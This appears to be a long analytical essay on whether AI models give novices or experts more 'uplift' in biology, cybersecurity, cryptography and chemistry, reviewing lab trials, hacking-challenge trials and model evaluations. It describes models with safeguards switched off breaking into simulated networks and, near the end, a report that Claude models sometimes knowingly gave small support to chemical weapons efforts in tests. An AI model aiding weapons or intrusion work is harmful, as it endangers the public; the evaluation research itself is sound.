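Anthropic reports experts' ratings of the help provided by Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. These ratings don't measure uplift, because no internet-only group did the same work.

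The wording of the middle rating still suggests that a model might help experts most in neighbouring fields, where they are novices but can read the papers, even if it adds little in their own. Anthropic's scale doesn't separate these two kinds of help.

Anthropic upgraded the model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these ratings apply to an earlier version.

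### Whether novices or experts gain more

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the virology test, the novices scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222. But the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The study did not test experts with AI, so it shows that novices with AI can outscore unaided experts, but not which group would gain more from using AI.

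OpenAI's trial included both biologists and students who used AI, and the biologists gained over three times as much as the students. But only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students may have gained less because their model was more likely to refuse. They were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended.

Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.1 involved a smaller difference in expertise. It paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants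 who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

The model seems to have closed most of the gap between general and specialist biologists, but no team worked without it, so the size of the original gap is unknown. The specialists still had an advantage because they noticed small technical problems, including a trade-off the model had missed. Across its tests, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

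Zhang and colleagues' novices were poorly placed to catch mistakes. Most tried to verify what the models told them, yet when AI users said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 0.45 on average. (The internet-only group did worse, at roughly 0.35.)

Whether a novice or an expert gains more may therefore depend on the length of the task. Suppose someone is transcribing a faded sheet of medieval music, and each hard-to-read passage calls for one judgement. The first two columns for a single passage are invented. The figures for six passages assume that the six judgements are independent and must all be right.

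| Person and task | Internet alone | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, one passage | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| Expert, one passage | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Novice, six passages | 0.1% | 18% | 18 points |
| Expert, six passages | 12% | 53% | 41 points |

The novice gains more than the expert on a single passage, because the novice has more left to learn, but gains less on the whole sheet, where the novice's remaining mistakes add up. The novice's score on the whole sheet still rises far more in proportion, since it starts from almost nothing. Even with the same model and subject, short exam questions will tend to show larger gains for novices, and long plans larger gains for experts.

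Scarcity also affects novices and experts differently. Where a field has papers but no lessons, experts can already read the papers, so AI should help novices more. Where papers are also scarce, the model makes more mistakes, and experts may be the only people who gain much because they are better able to spot bad answers. Even for experts, general training may not be enough. Esvelt's biologists lacked the specific knowledge needed to see that the model was wrong.

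### How to test the hypothesis directly

None of these studies, and apparently no other published uplift study, deliberately varied how much teaching material was available. The tasks in these studies differ in difficulty, length and marking as well as in documentation, so even a perfect ranking of tasks by internet-only score would not isolate the effect of scarcity.

A direct test would vary the teaching material while keeping the subject and task the same. Researchers could invent a harmless subject, such as a new dance notation, and describe it in 40 technical notes in the style of specialists writing for each other. They would also write a good beginner's guide. Every participant would get the same task, such as recording a short dance from a video in the notation, but researchers would randomly assign the materials. Half of the participants with each set of materials could also use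 a model that can read the same documents.

If AI helps most where lessons are scarce but a written record exists, the results should look something like these invented ones:

| Materials | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the notes and the beginner's guide | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| All the notes, no guide | 15% | 50% | 35 points |
| Half the notes, no guide | 5% | 12% | 7 points |

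Removing the guide should make AI more useful, and then removing half the notes should make it less useful again. If AI helped just as much when everyone had the guide, that would count against the scarcity hypothesis. If it helped even more with half the notes missing, that would favor the simple version of the hypothesis, in which AI helps more as expertise gets scarcer, over the version in which it helps most at moderate scarcity.

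Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. It would use the first two rows to estimate a difference between two differences, 35 minus 10, and each of the four success rates adds its own uncertainty. The researchers would need about 107 people for each rate, or nearly 430 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that 25-point effect at the usual level of statistical significance. A pilot should also check that some beginners can finish the task without AI, since a row of zeros would be hard to interpret.

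A model can't have learned anything about an invented subject in training. The experiment would therefore test how well models explain documents, but not whether they have learned obscure knowledge that a search would miss. To test that, researchers would need real subjects, perhaps a few dozen crafts and hobbies. Before anyone attempted the tasks, separate judges would rate how much teaching material a beginner could find in an hour. The researchers would independently measure the size of the written record by counting documents in public training text, as Kandpal and colleagues did.

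Real subjects also differ in how hard they are to learn. To allow for this, the researchers could ask a specialist in each craft to write the missing lesson and give it to a third group of novices. They could then calculate

share of the gap closed by AI = (score with AI − internet-only score) ÷ (score with the lesson − internet-only score)

If novices score 10% with the internet, 40% with AI and 70% with the lesson, AI produces half the gain that a good lesson could. In a harder craft, the scores might be 10%, 15% and 20%. AI again produces half the lesson's gain, although that is only five points. The gap between the internet-only score and the lesson score would also directly measure how much the lack of teaching holds beginners back. No existing study provides such a measure.

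Studies using harmless subjects would not measure the effects of refusals or any filtering of hazardous text, so their results would show what models can teach rather than what a particular product will teach. They would also cover only desk work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on the Active Site trial, warns that models' strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much they help people in a physical laboratory.

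## Whether laboratory trials support the scarcity hypothesis

A novice can get a good written answer from an AI model and still fail at the lab work. Active Site ran the largest published trial to test this in the summer of 2025. The AI group completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than the internet-only group. The AI group's clearest gain was in a skill with plenty of free lessons, where the simple scarcity hypothesis predicts little benefit.

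That is evidence against the simple hypothesis, but it is not strong, because few people in either group completed the harder tasks and the trial's design makes comparisons between tasks risky.

### Eight weeks with goals but no instructions

The 153 participants came from around Boston, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Each could spend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped lab. They got safety training but no lessons in lab work, and were told only the goal of each task. They had to work out which supplies they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

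The trial randomly assigned 76 people to the internet-only group and 77 to the AI group. The internet-only group could use search engines, journals, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post questions. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, and the scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

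Three of the five tasks made up a core workflow that stood in for producing a virus. They were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and virus production, for which the trial used a virus that can't reproduce by itself. A warm-up task tested how accurately people could measure tiny volumes of liquid, and the final task was to measure RNA. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

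Five people in the internet-only group did so (6.6%), and four in the AI group (5.2%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial, gives the percentages for each task, from which these counts follow:

| Task | Internet alone (of 76) | With AI (of 77) | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 59 | 63 | 4 points | 1.1 | 1.3 |
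| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | 14 points | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | −3 points | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | 6 points | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 4 points | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | −1 point | 0.8 | 0.8 |

None of these differences was statistically significant.

### What so few successes can show

Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead on the main measure. The researchers had assumed a much larger gap, with 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group finishing, and chose the size of the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

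With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). The uncertainty range for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against the huge effect in the researchers' plan, but weak evidence against a doubling.

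The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is less trustworthy than the main measure. The estimate also averages over the tasks, so it can't show whether AI helped more where lessons were scarce.

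The AI group did tend to get further before failing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that AI users had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps it tracked. More of them also started each task. This fits the idea that a model helps beginners get started in a subject, even if it can't get them to the end.

### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 people predicted before seeing the results. They surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

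| Forecasters | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, but they also predicted the smallest ratio. They seem to have assumed that a motivated beginner could learn lab work from the internet, with AI adding a bit more. Their predicted baseline was more than four times too high. Like the Soviet weapons scientist who thought terrorists would find his work easy, they may have forgotten how much they had to learn. Because there were only 17 virologists, the gap between them and the other forecasters could partly be luck.

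Specialists may be bad judges of how well the internet teaches their subject, so asking them may be a poor way to test the scarcity hypothesis. Novices who have just spent an hour searching may be better judges.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it.

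### A well-taught skill with a clear gain

In the internet-only group, 55% succeeded at cell culture, though the researchers had expected them to find it hard. People traditionally learn it from a mentor, because it takes practice to keep everything sterile and to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the researchers suggest that a demonstration may teach such skills better than text.

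So the public baseline for this skill was strong, which fits Jia and colleagues' argument that lessons in basic lab skills are easy to find. Online lessons clearly helped a lot, but they don't explain all of the participants' success, since many participants studied biology and all of them had free use of a laboratory.

Cell culture showed the largest difference of any task, with 68.8% of AI users succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. If AI helps little where good lessons exist, the gain in cell culture should have been small.

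This gain could still be due to chance. The P value was 0.059, meaning that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time. The researchers ran the same test on four tasks, and if those tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value this low by luck alone is about one in five. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80% against 62.5%, with a P value of 0.025). But people who are doing badly may stop coming, so that comparison is less reliable than one that includes everybody.

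If the gain is real, it may point to a flaw in the reasoning behind the scarcity hypothesis, which treats a model as a substitute for a lesson, when it could also supplement one. A learner can see good technique in a video but can't find out from it why their own cells died. Participants with AI made fewer web searches than the internet-only group, yet they kept watching videos. They may have watched to see how to do something, then asked a model about their own results. In that case, AI might help most in subjects that already have good videos.

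Between the second week and the eighth, AI users lowered their ratings of how much AI had helped them, while people in the internet-only group became more convinced that it would have helped.

### The clearest gain may not be the largest

The trial could also measure a gain better in cell culture than in the other core tasks, because around half the participants succeeded, giving it many successes and failures to compare. The comparison for RNA measurement rests on eight people against five.

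Measured as a ratio, AI's benefit was larger for virus production and RNA measurement than for cell culture. If cloning is excluded, the ratios rise steadily from 1.1 to 1.6 as the baseline falls, which fits the scarcity hypothesis. But low baselines tend to produce high ratios anyway, and the odds ratios for the three tasks are about equal. The trial therefore contradicts the simple hypothesis in percentage points, weakly supports it in ratios if cloning is excluded, and provides little evidence either way in odds ratios.

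Comparing tasks has more serious problems than the choice of measure. Participants decided which tasks to attempt and when. The researchers released the tasks on different dates, so participants had less time for some than for others. A new OpenAI model also became available at the start of the seventh week. Some tasks were harder than others for reasons unrelated to how well they are taught.

Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and 53 AI users qualified, compared with 42 people in the internet-only group. Among those who qualified, 26% of AI users and 21% of the others succeeded, a ratio of 1.2 instead of the 1.5 among all participants. About half of AI's apparent advantage in virus production therefore came from its advantage in cell culture. Even the lower ratio doesn't isolate AI's effect on virus production, because the people who qualified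 were no longer a random selection, and the AI users among them had usually qualified earlier and had more time left.

A future trial could vary the lessons available within one task instead of comparing different tasks. Since YouTube was the most helpful resource, researchers could block video for a random half of the AI group and a random half of the internet-only group. If a model can replace a lesson, blocking video should reduce performance much less in the AI group than in the internet-only group, whereas if a model works best alongside a lesson, the AI group's performance should drop by as much or more. Cell culture would suit this trial well because baseline performance is high enough for a drop to show.

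### A planning step that no lesson covered

Cloning was the only individual task in which AI users did slightly worse. Participants first had to choose, on paper, materials and a method that would work together. The general technique is standard, but the choice depended on the materials in this trial, so no tutorial could contain the answer.

Under the simple scarcity hypothesis, a model should be most useful at a step like this, because a search engine could explain the principles but the participant still had to apply them to an unfamiliar case. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong advice.

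The participants had all the data they needed, and the general rules are well known. The models failed to apply those rules to new data, which is a failure of reasoning more than of knowledge. A supporter of the moderate version could reply that the model had no record to draw on because nobody had written about this particular choice, but that explanation would be made after the fact and doesn't quite fit the evidence. If the failure was mainly one of reasoning, the amount written about a subject is a poor guide to how much a model can help with a problem like this.

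Rodriguez and colleagues found from the participants' notebooks that only 29 AI users had a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The original scoring did not show this because it counted a request for materials as correct if it included the right items, even alongside several wrong ones.

If all 60 AI users who requested materials had chosen correctly and then finished at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This estimate is optimistic, but it shows that wrong advice could have hidden a substantial gain.

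Better advice probably couldn't have changed the trial's main result. Even if it had doubled the number of AI users who completed the whole core workflow, from four to eight, a trial of this size would usually fail to detect a difference between eight and the comparison group's five.

The count of 29 includes only people who had AI. In the internet-only group, 14 people completed the cloning task, and under the original scoring that group requested the right materials about as often as AI users did. Presumably many people in the internet-only group also chose the wrong materials, even though no model had misled them. Wrong advice can therefore explain why AI didn't help with this step, but these results don't show that AI made anyone perform worse.

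Models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and also handle poorly written questions much better, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. This improvement may matter more in fields where expertise is scarce. A beginner in a badly taught field doesn't know the right terms or which details to include, so most of their questions will be poor. A model that handles such questions well could raise uplift there even if it has no new information about the subject.

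### Ten novices at Los Alamos

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was also inconclusive. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no lab experience to carry out a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five AI users completed the procedure, compared with one of the five who didn't use AI. This difference could be due to chance. If AI had made no difference and four of the ten participants were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the AI group about a quarter of the time.

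People who failed could try again. The researchers say that four AI users and three people in the internet-only group succeeded within two attempts. But their description of the second attempts adds only one success to the internet-only group's original one, for a total of two. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, reproduces a figure caption in which the AI group leads by one person, so that description may be wrong. Each group had five people, so one person changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

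Experts also assisted participants who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write a better prompt. This was sensible for a pilot meant to find problems in the study's design, but it means neither group's success rate shows what people can do with only a computer to help them.

The researchers concluded that their task had "low resolving power", because people without AI mostly managed it. They recommend choosing tasks that very few people can complete with the internet alone, or making ordinary tasks harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. This would make uplift easier to detect, but it would be a bad way to choose tasks for testing the scarcity hypothesis. If every trial used tasks that the internet-only group couldn't complete, nobody would learn how much AI adds to well-taught skills, and judging by cell culture, it may add a fair amount. The difficulty of diagnosing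 a mislabelled sample also has little to do with a shortage of public instruction.

The study's observations are more useful than its success rates. While preparing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could listen, speak and watch video, but it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The final study used o1, which seemed to avoid the problem, though some participants said its long answers slowed them down. A model can describe a technique well and still be wrong about the machine on the bench, because equipment varies between labs. So even a well-documented subject includes some scarce information, which a novice may not recognise as scarce.

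### Results from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has been more positive about AI's help in the lab. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high (range 2.8 to 7.9) for people with AI as for those with only the internet. This is close to the odds ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for written biology tasks, and well above any result in the Active Site trial.

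The report also says that novices in AISI's internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model. It doesn't give the number of participants or the success rate without AI, so this is evidence that novices can do the work with AI, but not that AI raised their success rate. In Active Site's cell culture task, 69% of novices in the AI group succeeded at a supposedly difficult skill, and anyone who saw only that group's results might have credited the model with all of that success.

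AISI also reports that people who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The model's advice may have worked, or determined people may both ask more questions and do better lab work. Active Site found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture, but its estimate was also positive and too uncertain to rule out a moderate link.

AISI's other lab-related results come from testing models alone, without novices. By its measure, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on troubleshooting questions. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts on questions that included photographs of the kind a confused beginner might take. A model that judges photographs well could help with some of the visual judgement that people usually learn from a mentor. But in the Active Site trial, which took place at about the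 same time, participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

In another early sign of the planning problem, AISI found that models could look up the components for a biological design task but struggled to complete the design correctly. Like the wrong advice in the cloning task, this suggests that finding information had become easier for models than applying it to a particular case.

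EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) dates these findings to December 2025 and repeats AISI's warning that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work. AISI said then that it hoped to publish more of its laboratory research. A later AISI biology study, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), took place entirely on computers.

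### What is known about 2026 models

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models. Such trials are slow to organise. METR reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running.

Newer tests mostly give lab problems to models on their own. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to a novice's situation than exam questions are, because real results are often ambiguous, but no novice takes part.

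The most relevant test for scarce knowledge is *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is different from the LAB-Bench that Zhang and colleagues used. It uses 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, which a model is unlikely to have seen online. The model gets the records up to the moment of the decision and has to choose the next experiment. The test scores its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, based on what the laboratory decided.

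The two best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. This may understate how good their choices were, since a laboratory's decision isn't always the only reasonable one. The models were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues showed, using only one-sentence hints, that the models had the knowledge they needed.

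An expert could supply such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice usually couldn't. Similarly, in Esvelt's study of written predictions, a model gave its best answers to the one person who already knew what to ask. If this is still true of current models, AI uplift in rarely taught subjects will reach people who know enough to guide the model before it reaches beginners.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected gradual improvement. They predicted that 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure in cloning came from advice that newer models may get right, so 7% could well be too low. If 7% is correct, though, a repeat of the same size would have almost no chance of distinguishing the AI group from an internet-only group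 with a 6.6% completion rate, and the researchers would learn more from tasks that about half of the participants can finish.

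## Whether the pattern holds across dual-use fields

The simple scarcity hypothesis, that AI helps most where lessons are scarce, fits cybersecurity poorly. It implies that AI should help least in fields anyone can study for free. People can learn hacking from free courses, textbooks, videos and practice websites, yet AI agents now carry out attacks on practice systems that almost everyone in a 2025 trial failed to complete. Other dual-use fields outside biology have too little controlled evidence to support or refute the hypothesis.

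| Field | Public teaching | Evidence on AI | Does the simple hypothesis fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Abundant, including free practice exercises | A randomised trial, many tests of models alone, reports of real attacks | Poorly |
| Cryptography | Good textbooks and courses, though few people reach research level | New weaknesses that experts found using models | Unclear, since no novices took part |
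| Chemistry | Schools and universities teach it almost everywhere | Expert ratings and tests of model behaviour | Untested |
| Nuclear and radiological technology | University courses in physics and safety; weapons design is secret | Mainly precautionary safeguards | Untested |
| Missiles | Engineering degrees and hobby rocketry; military designs are mostly secret | Accounts of misuse | Untested |

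The column on teaching gives rough judgements about whole fields, not measurements.

### The same hacking challenges in 2025 and 2026

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill tried to break into practice systems. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The trial used three "attack chains", each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack.

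AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people finished a chain. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

That gap may be due to chance. Even if everyone attempted this chain and the participants split evenly into four groups of about 39, the margin of error could be around 22 points on each gain and 31 points on the gap between them. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

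Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on. Free lessons presumably cover the first steps of hacking better than the later ones, so if the scarcity hypothesis held, novices should have gained more on the later questions. But if few novices reached those questions, the trial had little chance of detecting a gain on them.

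The models also refused requests from half of the AI users, and 40% of those users had to follow up at least three times. A fully cooperative model might therefore have helped more.

A competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggests that experts may gain more from AI than novices do. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, over three days and 36 challenges. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled ones had weaker results. Nothing suggests that the company assigned AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Directing an agent may also take more judgement than asking a chatbot questions.

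RAND then tested newer AI on its own challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

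This was not an uplift study, since no novices took part and no new group worked without AI. The earlier trial does supply a rough baseline, though. If novices could run Claude Code as RAND's researchers did, their uplift on the harder chains would be close to 100 percentage points, in a field full of free lessons. (Some of the times and costs may be too low, because one model took advantage of progress that a different model had left behind.)

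Free hacking lessons did not become scarce while AI went from barely helping to solving everything, so the amount of teaching material can't explain the change. Over that period, the models improved and began doing the work instead of advising someone else. The scarcity hypothesis mostly assumes that people use a model to learn, but someone who can hand over the whole job doesn't need to learn how to do it.

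A supporter of the hypothesis might reply that eight hours is too short for public lessons to help. Someone who needs Spanish for a meeting this afternoon has to use a translation program, even though free courses would be enough given a year. Similarly, beginners with a year to study might have done much better on RAND's harder chains without AI. This is a good reply, but it changes the hypothesis from a shortage of public expertise to a shortage of learners' time, which can occur in any field, however well documented.

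### Faster attacks that are not new

Models have since become better at hacking than the ones RAND tested. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April so they could secure their software. Epoch distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into something an attacker can use.

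Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index of how well AI models exploit flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (uncertainty range: 3 to 13 months). The index compares models with earlier ones, so it measures progress, not uplift.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was about 3.6 times the 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them for this purpose.

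One exception was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Several AI tools had reportedly checked it before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So a new model may add little where other tools have searched thoroughly. This supports the general point about baselines, but the baseline here was the amount of earlier checking, not the number of lessons available.

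By December, models could also get through better-defended networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Breaking in took more than repeating a published solution. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

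Real attackers seem to be using AI for more ordinary work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers combine publicly available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The resulting agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

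The NCSC still describes this as "an uplift in capability", which is reasonable because an attacker who can try many more targets will breach more of them, even without learning a new technique. The scarcity hypothesis leaves out this kind of help, which comes from doing familiar work with less effort and could be largest in fields with a lot of public know-how to automate. The resulting attacks are also easier to defend against than a new method would be. The agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that these noisy attacks are easy to detect for now.

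The NCSC's account can't show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway. Attackers might have used the same software by hand, though presumably against fewer targets.

### Whether a computer can check the result

A rival explanation for the gains in cybersecurity is that a computer can quickly check whether a hacking attempt got into the target system. This quick check makes hacking easy for a model to practise during training, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's developers found, and it also helps while someone is using the model.

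Suppose each attempt at a puzzle has a 10% chance of success, and a model makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the model can test each answer, it can stop at the right one, but if nobody can test them, the user has to pick one of the 20, with a 10% chance of being right. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but even a partial check can help a lot.

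Epoch AI describes something like this in the model Mythos Preview. Because Mythos Preview is good at writing exploits, it can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which seems to reduce false alarms. The check isn't perfect, since the model still raised four false alarms in curl.

An attacker may get clearer feedback than a defender. A successful break-in is obvious to the attacker, but a quiet month might mean either that the defences worked or that nobody noticed the intruder. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that AI favours attackers for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems".

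Four harmless tasks show where the two explanations disagree:

| Task | Lessons | Can a computer check it quickly? | Gain if scarcity matters most | Gain if checking matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming in a popular language | Plentiful | Yes | Small | Large |
| Programming in an obscure language with a good manual | Scarce | Yes | Large | Large |
| Baking a loaf | Plentiful | No | Small | Small |
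| Repairing a hurdy-gurdy | Scarce | No | Large | Small |

AI has produced large gains in cybersecurity, where lessons are plentiful and a computer can check the work. This supports the explanation that AI helps most where work is easy to check, rather than where public expertise is scarce. So does the old trial in which AI sped up the writing of a basic web server. AI didn't help with the cloning task in the Active Site trial, where no lesson covered the choice of materials and participants couldn't quickly find out whether they had chosen well. The same trial's cell culture task fits neither explanation well, because AI users seemed to gain even though lessons were plentiful and a computer couldn't check the work.

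Cybersecurity differs from other dual-use fields in more than how easily results can be checked. It has an enormous written record, attacks require few physical materials, and an AI agent can do the whole job without human physical labor. Developers have also worked hard to make their models good at programming, which their customers value. All of these factors would produce large gains in cybersecurity, so we can't tell from this field alone which matters most.

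The two programming languages would make a better test. Researchers could give novices the same puzzles in both, with the same automatic checker, and see whether AI helps more in the language that has no tutorials. They could then switch off the checker for half the participants and measure how much the gains from AI shrink. They would have to choose the languages carefully, since an obscure one may also be harder to learn.

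### Cryptography and results nobody had written down

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, has good textbooks and free university courses. Cryptographers also publish their designs so that others can try to break them, which gives the field an unusually open written record. But these sources can't cover weaknesses that haven't been discovered.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public, and they are withholding their methods.

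Cryptographers would presumably have known about these weaknesses already if a published source had described them, so the models seem to have helped people go beyond the written record. This counts against the view that AI can offer only what someone has written down. It also complicates the moderate version of the scarcity hypothesis, in which AI's help diminishes once the record runs out. A model can get a long way in mathematics by reasoning from what is known, but it cannot deduce the habits of a single workshop, such as which glue its founder preferred.

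The announcement doesn't measure uplift. The users were researchers at two leading AI companies, working with models that the public can't use, and the announcement doesn't separate their contribution from the models'. A novice with the same model might have found nothing, or might not have recognised a discovery.

Results published in July add evidence about the role of checking. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two findings its researchers made with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improves an attack on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use.

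*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the code for the first result and see that it works, but the second is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but an expert may still have to make sure that the proof is about the right claim. So models can contribute to discoveries that have no simple automatic test, at least when experts are there to judge the results. This counts against the strictest version of the checking explanation and again suggests that some of AI's help reaches experts first.

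### Little controlled evidence on chemistry and nuclear technology

Schools teach basic chemistry to millions of people, so the simple scarcity hypothesis predicts little uplift in the basics. Developers have published some relevant material, but much of it does not test this prediction. The chemists' ratings of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, had no comparison group.

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, in certain test settings where they could operate a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of support to chemical weapons efforts. The test shows that the models were sometimes willing to help, but not how much their help added.

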